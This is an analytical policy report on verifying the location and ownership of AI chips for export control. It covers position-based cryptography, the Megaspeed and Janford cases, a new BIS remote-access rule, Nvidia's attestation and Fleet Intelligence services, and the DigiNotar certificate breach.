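In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues asked whether a device could prove its location with no other credential. In their basic setting, several verifiers are placed at known points around the claimed position. The verifiers can communicate secretly with each other, send messages at the speed of light and time the answers exactly, but they share no key with the device. There can be many opponents, who can hold copies of the device and also communicate secretly with each other.

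The theorem is that no protocol can securely verify a position in this setting, even if the opponents have only ordinary computing power, so encryption does not get around it. A group of opponents surrounding the claimed position can together learn everything that a device at that position would learn. They are closer to the verifiers, and the time this saves is always enough for them to confer. Because the honest device has no secret that the opponents lack, the verifiers receive the same messages at the same moments whether or not anyone is at the claimed position. Adding verifiers doesn't help, because the group never needs more members than there are verifiers.

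Chandran and colleagues proved that secure protocols exist if the verifiers can broadcast more random data than the opponents can store. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues note in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that those proofs also depended on a further limit on what the opponents could do. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2014) proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that secure verification remains impossible even with quantum messages if the opponents can share an unlimited amount of entanglement, a quantum correlation between separated particles.

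In its review of earlier work, the 2009 paper briefly mentions the important exception to the theorem for AI chips. Verifiers can avoid the problem of cloned devices by giving every prover, in advance, tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and that nobody can copy. A chip with a secure device key is such hardware, so the theorem does not apply to it. If operators can copy or lend the keys, the theorem's assumptions are much closer to the truth. A regulator that loses confidence in the keys therefore can't compensate by buying more landmarks.

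### Chips declared in Kuala Lumpur and held in Shenzhen

Suppose an operator declares that its chips are at site A in Kuala Lumpur but keeps them at site B in Shenzhen. The operator writes the inventory report itself. The nearest landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and belongs to someone else.

The ownership record would not reveal the move, because the operator supplies the site listed on it. The record may still name the right owner. A freight company's papers could reveal the move, but only if someone outside the operator's control wrote them and someone else compared them with the record.

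If the chip's signing key is secure, location attestation cannot support an ownership entry that places the chip in Kuala Lumpur when it is in Shenzhen. A signed reply from Shenzhen needs about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The operator can delay or block that reply, but cannot produce the 4-millisecond reply that an honest site in Kuala Lumpur could give. The two records then disagree, as regulators hope they will, but the verifier has only a missing confirmation, as it would for servers in storage. If the verifier accepts the operator's excuse of a bad network, the operator in effect controls both records.

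A verifier could test an operator's claim that a bad connection slowed its replies by pinging other companies' chips nearby. If chips in the same part of Kuala Lumpur reply in 3 milliseconds, the claim is less plausible. The verifier could also compare the replies with the site's own history. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in the network can have the same effect. AI Frontiers adds that slowed replies would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. How suspicious this is depends on the false-alarm rate, and a wide range isn't suspicious if half of all honest sites produce one too.

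Suppose someone has copied the keys. A valid reply can come from site A in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds while the chips are at work in Shenzhen. The timing is accurate, but it measures the distance to a copy of the key. The location attestation and the inventory report both give site A, so they seem to confirm each other independently. The operator is the common cause of both failures, since it wrote the report and had physical access to the chips. Denser landmarks would make the false location more convincing, because they would place the copied key more precisely at site A.

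A secure key is also of limited use when A and B are close together. IAPS mentions Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 kilometers apart. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about two thirds of a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. If site B is across the street from site A and controlled by a customer whom the export terms exclude, no realistic ping will distinguish the two sites.

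### Making evasion more expensive

Supporters of location checks mostly accept that determined opponents could beat them, but argue that a check only has to make evasion more costly. Avellar and Grunewald take this view of verification in general, and IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

IAPS distinguishes opponents by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. An American technology company would spend little on cheating and would hate to be caught, so even a weak check should deter it. A shell company might spend more but still wants to stay hidden. IAPS thinks a check would probably deter it too, because the company would have to keep every reading plausible. A hostile state may not care about discovery, in which case the check mainly adds expense and some risk of a mistake that exposes the smuggling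 network.

The reply is persuasive for small smugglers but less so for large ones, because the cost of beating the check may not grow with the size of the shipment. Suppose it is a one-time cost of $5 million. Someone who diverts 100 chips pays $50,000 per chip, which probably makes the business unprofitable, while someone who diverts 10,000 pays $500 per chip and can easily absorb it. If beating the check instead costs $5,000 per chip, the larger smuggler pays $50 million. A check therefore deters large-scale diversion much better if each chip has its own key and copying one key doesn't make it easier to copy the next.

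Large smugglers could probably afford to spend a lot. At the prices reported in the Taiwan case, the servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would have sold for about $510 million more than their US price.

The comparison with a spam filter is also incomplete, because a regulator may well treat a near reading as proof that a site is in order, while nobody trusts a message just because it reached the inbox. If BIS cancels an inspection because the pings look good, an operator with copied keys is better off than it would be with no location check at all.

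This could happen under Huizenga's text, which treats pings and audits as alternatives. CAIS Action Fund proposes audits for data centers with no outside connection. An operator whose chips would fail a ping then has a reason to say its site is offline, and Commerce would need to check that claim with someone else. Among sites that do respond to pings, BIS could put off visits to those with near readings, while still visiting some of them now, chosen at random.

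## Megaspeed: chips in permitted countries and an uncertain owner

The main question about Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, may be who decides what its chips compute. Megaspeed buys Nvidia hardware, places it in data centers in Southeast Asia and sells the computing power. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that no other company in Southeast Asia imported more of it.

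No one has proven that any of Megaspeed's own chips reached China, and the company denies wrongdoing, but the US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, its parent company and several related firms to its trade blacklist, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

### The registered owner and the people in charge

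AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports from business filings that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. It is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The filings list Tan Yong Peng as a director and Ng Wei Shi Khloe as company secretary of both companies. Both officers are Singapore citizens.

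C4ADS looked beyond Megaspeed's registered parent and found a network of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties could range from an old job to a controlling share, so the finding justifies further questions but doesn't establish who controls Megaspeed.

The filings also seem to be a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed. Press reports say Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, stopped being managing director in November 2023. But US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025. Singapore's government describes her as one of the company's key controllers. Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense, but they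 warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. An exporter that relied on the list of officers might have missed her role for 21 months.

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Nearly all the imports C4ADS counted must therefore have arrived in 2024 and 2025. Yet the company's cash flow statement shows less than $1 million of investment in 2024, so customers or suppliers probably financed most of the hardware.

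### The money behind the hardware

Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne published the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the sum in Singapore dollars. The total does not measure how much hardware Megaspeed bought, because it also includes deposits, loans and data-center agreements. About $300 million of it is for cloud services between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

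Some of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems are alike, the deposit covered the full price of the 615 systems. A customer who pays the full price in advance has a much stronger position than one who rents by the hour.

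Apex also had a claim on some equipment. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a June 2024 agreement, found in Malaysian corporate records, in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claim needs independent support. The deposit and the pledge provide some, but they don't make Apex the owner. A lender doesn't own the equipment pledged to it, and a customer may pay a deposit early to reserve scarce capacity.

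The internal records do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely, and they do not show hardware reaching China. Commerce blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

### Site visits and congressional letters

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, US agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed this in a joint statement in November 2026. The statement does not include the check's result. It says only that the Justice Department then took the lead.

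Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. That may well be true, but finding every chip in its rack doesn't show who is using it. According to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Like Nvidia's visits, the count could show whether chips are missing, but only the compliance review could show who uses them.

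Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. She is also connected to Megaspeed, but that does not establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

Congress became involved after the press reported that Alice Huang had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the spying allegation. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia's directors said they had no grounds to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026).

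Much of the congressional inquiry is about how Commerce handled the case. In a November 12 letter published by the Senate Committee on Finance (2026), senior Democrats cite reports that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia contacted the department. The departments say the case moved to the Justice Department. House Democrats asked for records that would show which account is right, with a deadline of December 1, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce. Nvidia says it is cooperating with Congress and follows the government's export rules and sanctions lists.

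### When both records are accurate

In a front-company failure, the chip is at the recorded site and the recorded company holds it, but a restricted party controls that company, uses the chip or is due to receive it. A restricted party here means a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, or a subsidiary of such a company. Nobody has to falsify an invoice or copy a device key. The failure comes from wrongly assuming that the named company acts for itself.

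Neither record shows whether that assumption is true, so they fail together even though both are accurate. The records would match just as well for a front as for an honest cloud company, so a match doesn't help a regulator tell one from the other.

There are three variants, and the records differ in how much they can reveal about each.

| Variant | Ownership record | Location attestation |
|---|---|---|
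| A restricted party secretly owns or controls the named company | Could reveal it, if it covers beneficial owners and someone verifies them | Cannot reveal it |
| An independent owner rents computing power to a restricted customer | Could reveal it only if it also lists large customers | Cannot reveal it |
| The named company holds the chips for a while, then ships them on | Stays the same unless the company reports the transfer | Could reveal the move afterwards, through a missing or late reply |

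Apex's contracts look most like the second variant. A chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a local landmark server in the same few milliseconds whether its user is in the next building or in Hangzhou. The size of the deposit makes the case less clear, because a customer who has paid for the machines and holds a claim on some equipment may have considerable influence over the owner. A list of shareholders would not show that influence, but the Malaysian pledge did. The pledge is also probably more reliable than an ordinary declaration of ownership. An unregistered claim may be worthless if the borrower goes bankrupt, so a lender has a reason to disclose its claim that a hidden owner does not have.

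In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) made a similar point before most of the Megaspeed story was public. He noted that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. He concluded that Congress should drop location tracking and concentrate on customers, resellers and cloud services. The example is right, but the conclusion goes too far, because shipping chips to Shanghai changes their location record but can leave the company's ownership papers unchanged.

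### The real-estate company in Tampa

EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, describe a much simpler front. They allege that a company called Janford Realtor was the buyer of record for Nvidia chips bound for China and that it had never completed a real-estate deal.

Almost any question about Janford's business should have raised doubts, because a realtor has little use for data-center chips, and one with no completed sales has no obvious way to pay for them. A location check could also have helped, since the chips were allegedly bound for China. Once there, they would either have responded from China or failed to respond.

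Megaspeed is a harder case because it had an ordinary reason to buy chips. It is a cloud company with data-center agreements, real customers and a place in Nvidia's partner program. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia approved it within four days of its founding in 2023, presumably counting from its relaunch under the new name. AFP reporters who visited in November 2026 found no staff at its Singapore office and a two-desk coworking space at the Thai subsidiary's address. These findings are weaker evidence against Megaspeed than they would be against a company that claimed to keep its servers at those addresses, because Megaspeed's machines are in other companies' data centers.

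### What changed on November 19, 2026

In October 2023, as *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, BIS began to require a license for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips would be. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that this requirement was still in force. Exporting the chips to Singapore or Malaysia did not in itself require a license, so whether a shipment to Megaspeed needed one depended largely on who ultimately owned Swiftdata.

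A Chinese parent company has had good reason to keep its name out of ownership records. When BIS introduced case-by-case review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, its notice in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. One of its two main additions is the license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which Commerce had announced three days earlier. The requirement's exemption for American buyers also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports.

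The other addition applies to data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are for a data center that will directly or indirectly provide significant computing power to a restricted company. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the license. Exporters and data centers must also look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

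"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. About four of the 72-chip Blackwell racks that Megaspeed advertises would reach it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count together if their operator has linked them to work as a single system.

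### Removed or moved

The biggest change is to rentals, which neither record covers. Both the exporter and the data center must now ask about them. An operator that knowingly serves a large restricted customer without a license breaks the rule even if every chip is in its declared location.

But the answers will come from the operator and the customer. If the customer is a front, the operator may honestly report that it serves a small company in Singapore. The threshold has a similar weakness, because adding up a customer's computing power requires knowing which contracts belong to the same customer. An exporter's duty also depends on what it knows, and a good front reveals little. The requirement to investigate ownership helps if the exporter can find documents that the buyer did not write.

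If the owner is hidden, the rule mainly shifts the point of failure to the ownership declaration. The license test is based on the "ultimate parent company", but a beneficial owner need not be a company. Suppose a private investor in Shanghai owns a Singapore holding company, which owns a cloud business. Under a literal reading of the rule, the ultimate parent is in Singapore. The exporter should still discover the investor, because it must investigate ownership or control by persons in China. A shipment to Singapore also now needs a license anyway. In Japan, which is not among the five countries, the exporter's investigation might be the only safeguard.

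The American exemption relies on the same kind of declaration. Janford was a company in Florida. A front with an American address and no visible foreign parent could appear to qualify. On November 12, senators had separately urged Commerce to deal with US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Even so, a license requirement lets BIS refuse an export before the chips leave. Commerce was already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the year the company's assets reached $3 billion, and a license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have forced BIS to decide on each large order. BIS could have asked why a company with no revenue in 2023 needed so much hardware and who was paying for it. In a Los Angeles prosecution, the papers for shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore looked valid partly because exports to those countries did not require licenses then.

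How much this chance helps depends on how carefully BIS reads the applications. The November 12 letter accuses Commerce of approving chip sales to Chinese "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If that is accurate, BIS has licensed buyers whose addresses it could have checked with a visit, and beneficial owners are much harder to check.

The license may stop a suspicious buyer at the start, but the rule provides no way to detect whether a holding company ships the chips elsewhere after they arrive. Detecting that would still require a location attestation.

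### The argument over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) defends the rule by arguing that companies should not be able to use data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. This is a strong argument, since a developer needs the computing power, wherever the chip is. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in places like Malaysia and Thailand.

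The same report describes Commerce as "scrambling" to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. Beijing calls the controls "economic coercion". Commerce imposed the rule without the usual prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can still comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests they address the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

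Morrison Foerster's more serious objection is that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. This could matter a great deal to Megaspeed, whose recorded contracts with Apex predate the rule. Renting computing power to a Chinese company was widely understood to be legal, although the 2023 rules already restricted shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. A deposit that covers the full price of the machines makes it harder to tell whether Megaspeed was renting out computing power or acquiring chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

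Data centers that already served large restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Their applications should give BIS a first list of declared customers. Operators that don't apply will include those with no restricted customers and those that failed to identify theirs or chose not to report them.

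## The chipmaker's attestation service as a single source of trust

Even if BIS ran its own landmark servers, it would have to rely on Nvidia to locate an Nvidia chip. A landmark server can time a reply, but it needs a certificate from Nvidia to confirm that a genuine chip sent it. BIS may also depend on Nvidia's sales data to know who first bought the chip. A failure at Nvidia could then make both the location and ownership records wrong. No one is known to have falsified Nvidia's attestation results, so the risk is still hypothetical.

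### From device key to revocation

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and the state of its software to a distant verifier. Avellar and Grunewald want to build timing checks on attestation because existing chips have it.

Attestation starts with the device key. Alpay and Alpay describe the chip's identity as fused into the hardware, so an owner can't replace it. When a verifier sends a random number, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result.

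The verifier then needs to know whose signature it has received. Nvidia runs the certificate system for its own devices and issues each chip a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. The verifier follows the signatures from the chip's certificate up to Nvidia's root certificate, which it has to take on trust.

A genuine chip may still be running altered software, so Nvidia produces a file of reference measurements with each new driver or firmware version. These are the values that an unaltered chip should report, and they cover the hardware's settings, the firmware, parts of the driver, and the chip's state at startup and while it runs. Nvidia signs the files and keeps them in one central repository. It also offers a cloud service that compares a chip's report with the reference values and returns a signed result.

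The last link is revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate that is no longer trustworthy. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a server that gives the current status of any device certificate. Nvidia can also revoke software. According to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, customers must replace a revoked driver or firmware version with another.

A customer can make the comparison on its own computer, but it still needs Nvidia's root certificate, reference values and revocation data. In 2025 Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require a key from an Nvidia account starting August 15. In principle, Nvidia could refuse to give a verifier a key.

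### What a failure in each link would do

| Link | Failure | Effect on location attestation | Effect on ownership record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Someone copies a chip's key | The reply can come from wherever the copy is | Wrong if the registry accepts a chip's signature as proof of possession |
| Certificate | Nvidia's system certifies a key that is in no genuine chip | A chip that doesn't exist can pass | The same nonexistent chip can fill a gap in an inventory |
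| Reference measurements | Altered firmware counts as genuine | The chip may misuse its key | Little direct effect |
| Verification service | The service reports a pass for a bad reply | Wrong for anyone who sees only the result | Wrong if the registry relies on that result |
| Revocation | A stolen key stays valid, or an honest chip loses its certificate | A false pass or a false alarm | A stolen chip keeps its entry, or a lawful owner can't confirm one |

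If every chip has its own device key, each copied key compromises only one chip. But whoever controls the certificate-issuing system or the verification service can produce false certificates or false results for thousands of chips with little more effort than for one, which suits a large smuggler much better.

Even if altered firmware makes a chip handle its key in ways its designers didn't intend, distance still slows the chip's reply as long as the key stays inside.

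The effect on ownership records depends on how a registry identifies chips. Filings that list serial numbers would still identify the right chips if someone stole the device keys. But to compare a filing with a ping, the verifier needs the chipmaker's list of which key goes with which serial number. An error in that list would lead the verifier to check the wrong chip.

Wrong sales data alone would not make both records fail. If Nvidia's books show a chip going to a buyer in Malaysia when it went to China, the ownership record is wrong from the start, but the chip still can't reply quickly enough to a landmark in Malaysia to pass the location check. The records agree only if the same failure also affects the list of keys or the verification service.

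BIS could depend less on the service by collecting the signed replies and their timings as well as the results, because a stored "pass" can't be rechecked on its own. If BIS came to doubt Nvidia's computer, it could recheck the replies and timings on another one.

### Software that customers choose to install

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data centers, now called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program that collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia said that the service was optional, that the program could not change anything on the chip, and that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

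The announcement was about keeping data centers running and did not mention smuggling. But PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites a Reuters report that the software could estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. In this ping-based location check, the chipmaker owns the landmark servers.

Nvidia has since made the service generally available for free. The software checks each chip's integrity daily or on demand by sending the chip's signed measurements to the verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. Early customers included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The software can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though it can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The lack of Hopper attestation seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chips, since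 engineers have already used an H100's key for a location check.

On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's first scheduled appearance in Congress, Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the wider compliance program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

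Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud, and fewer than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia's count may also include Hopper chips, which the software can't attest.

Coverage will probably grow quickly, because buyers want Nvidia's approval. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. The executive would gladly promise to use the software if it helped his customers get chips. He also worries that the new export rules add delays for honest customers who have already passed screening.

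The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but it would not show who rents the chips. It might not cover Company-1 in the Super Micro case, which allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use and so would not have presented itself as a cloud company. Nvidia's main way to enforce the requirement is to threaten to stop selling, which won't deter a front company that has finished buying.

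### Intruders, insiders, governments and sales

An outside intruder has to get into Nvidia's systems and stay hidden. The intruder may want something unrelated to export controls, such as customers' data, and damage the attestation service incidentally. Ordinary security work is meant to stop such intrusions, and Nvidia has strong reasons to do it well.

A corrupt employee already has access, and the most dangerous would be one who could edit both the sales records and the list that matches chips to keys. Nvidia could require two people from different departments to approve such changes. That would stop one dishonest employee, but not an instruction from senior management.

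Governments can give orders that honest employees carry out. PC Gamer reports that Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chips. China could forbid its data centers to run the attestation software. The United States could ask for the locations of a foreign company's chips, or press Nvidia to revoke their certificates during a trade dispute. Foreign customers would then have a reason to distrust the service even if its attestations had always been correct.

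Commercial interest is harder to detect because it can affect judgment calls without anyone falsifying anything. If Nvidia makes those calls, it is judging its own customers when it decides how long a chip can go without responding before it counts as missing, whether a bad network is an acceptable excuse, and when a suspicion is strong enough to report.

Nvidia's public position has followed its interests fairly closely. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and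 Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. In October the company called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

Nvidia's interests have partly changed since November. It now needs Congress to believe that it can keep track of its chips, so it could lose more sales with a lax service than with a strict one. Huang (2026) told senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company can stop smuggling alone. That is probably true, and it is a reason to let someone other than Nvidia set the rules for what counts as a failed check.

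### DigiNotar

The web depends on certificates in a similar way. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. In summer 2011, an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites.

Browsers accepted the certificates because the signatures were valid. Every browser has a list of trusted authorities, and in 2011 any authority on the list could vouch for almost any website. DigiNotar was on the list, and its own systems had signed the certificates. Someone who held the Google certificate and could redirect a person's traffic could pose as Gmail. DigiNotar's revocation service didn't prevent this, because it returned "good" for any certificate the company had not revoked, and DigiNotar didn't know this one existed.

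DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it had found, and did not tell the public. The evidence that exposed the false Google certificate came from outside the company. Google's Chrome browser had a short built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. In late August, about seven weeks after the certificate was issued, a Chrome user in Iran tried to open Gmail, saw a warning, and asked about it on a Google help forum. The security firm Fox-IT later found that DigiNotar's revocation service had received queries about the certificate from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

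Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, which they published in 2013. Authorities enter new certificates in public logs that allow additions but no changes. Each log combines all its entries into one short digest, so outsiders who kept earlier digests could tell if someone altered or deleted an old entry. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because each step doubles the number of entries covered. Since 2018 Chrome has required logging for all newly issued public certificates. The logs let Google search for certificates in its own name that it never ordered, though they can't prevent false certificates from being issued.

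Nvidia could log its device certificates in the same way, with copies of the log's digest held at BIS and elsewhere. The number of certificates should match the number of working chips its manufacturers delivered, and a surplus of certificates would suggest that some belong to no real chip. Logging revocations would also make them hard to backdate.

Chip attestation differs from web certificates in who has a reason to look for false credentials. Google wants to find false certificates for Google, and the Gmail user had good reason to report the warning. An operator that has moved its chips benefits from the false identity and would not report it, so BIS or an auditor would have to check for false identities. Nvidia might also resist a public log because the number of entries would reveal its production.

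Copied device keys are a bigger problem for the analogy. DigiNotar's intruder needed new certificates, which a log would have shown, but someone who copies a chip's key can use the chip's existing certificate without adding an entry to the log.

Browser makers could also stop trusting DigiNotar because websites could buy certificates from its competitors. Anyone who stops trusting Nvidia's root certificate loses attestation for every Nvidia chip. A website can get a new key within minutes, but a key fused into a chip stays there until the chip is scrapped.

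### Fingerprints in place of keys

Researchers have extracted secret keys from several kinds of hardware designed to protect them. Tee and Happel do not report an extraction from an Nvidia chip, but they consider one possible. Their fingerprint, which is based on small manufacturing differences between chips, is meant to make an extracted key less useful.

The method makes threads on many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter. Each thread records the value it finds, which shows when it got its turn. The order differs slightly from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. A random seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and how long each waits before joining. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an old fingerprint cannot answer a new challenge. Someone runs the test on every chip before sale and stores the seeds and fingerprints, and the verifier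 later repeats the test with one of the stored seeds.

Tee and Happel ran their test ten times on each of 24 H200 chips with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and two as later checks. The better of the two checks always picked the right chip, but the sample was so small that the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5 percent, the bottom of their 95 percent confidence interval. At that accuracy, a round of checks on 10,000 honest chips would misidentify about 150.

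The test was also easier than a regulator's task. It looked for the closest match among 24 chips, all of which were in the records. A regulator needs to know whether a reply comes from one particular chip or from something that isn't in the records at all. Some chip will always be the closest match, so the regulator would need a limit on how far a reply can differ from a chip's record before it fails. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still have to test more chips and find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Transport matters a great deal if chips are first measured before sale. They also have not shown that nobody could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass.

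With fingerprints, attestation would depend on stored answers instead of keys. If Nvidia takes and keeps the measurements, it is still the single source of trust, and anyone who stole the file could use it to impersonate those chips. The verifier can also use each seed only once. A weekly check over five years would take 260 seeds, and at eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, the first measurement would occupy each chip for about 1.7 hours. But a second party can measure the same chip without Nvidia's help. BIS or a server builder could keep its own set of answers, whereas it can't keep a copy of a device key because the key never leaves the chip.

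### One signature algorithm behind both records

Records from two different companies can still depend on the same signature algorithm. If chips signed their replies with the algorithm that exporters use to sign electronic filings, anyone who learned to forge its signatures could forge both records without stealing keys or breaking into Nvidia's or BIS's systems.

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies informed the US government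 and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

The statement does not specify which algorithms are affected, whether the weaknesses affect signatures or only encryption, how much computing power an attack would need, or whether AI chips use the affected methods. A flaw in encryption could expose the contents of a filing without letting anyone forge one. The statement is not evidence that anyone can forge a location attestation today, but it is a good reason to find out which algorithms each record uses.

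Newer algorithms can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no production systems. Signing each record with two unrelated algorithms would be safer, because a forger would have to break both.

Chips are harder to update than filing systems. Even if new firmware lets a chip create a key for a new algorithm, the verifier needs proof that the new key belongs to the same chip. The obvious proof is a signature made with the old key, which is reliable only while the old algorithm is secure. Nvidia and BIS would need to finish replacing the keys before a practical attack on that algorithm appears, or inspect the chips in person.

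### Whether a mandate makes chips less secure

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, objects that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would create new weaknesses in the chips it covers. American and allied customers use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military systems are. The group also fears the mechanism could let an attacker disable chips, because the Senate version ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

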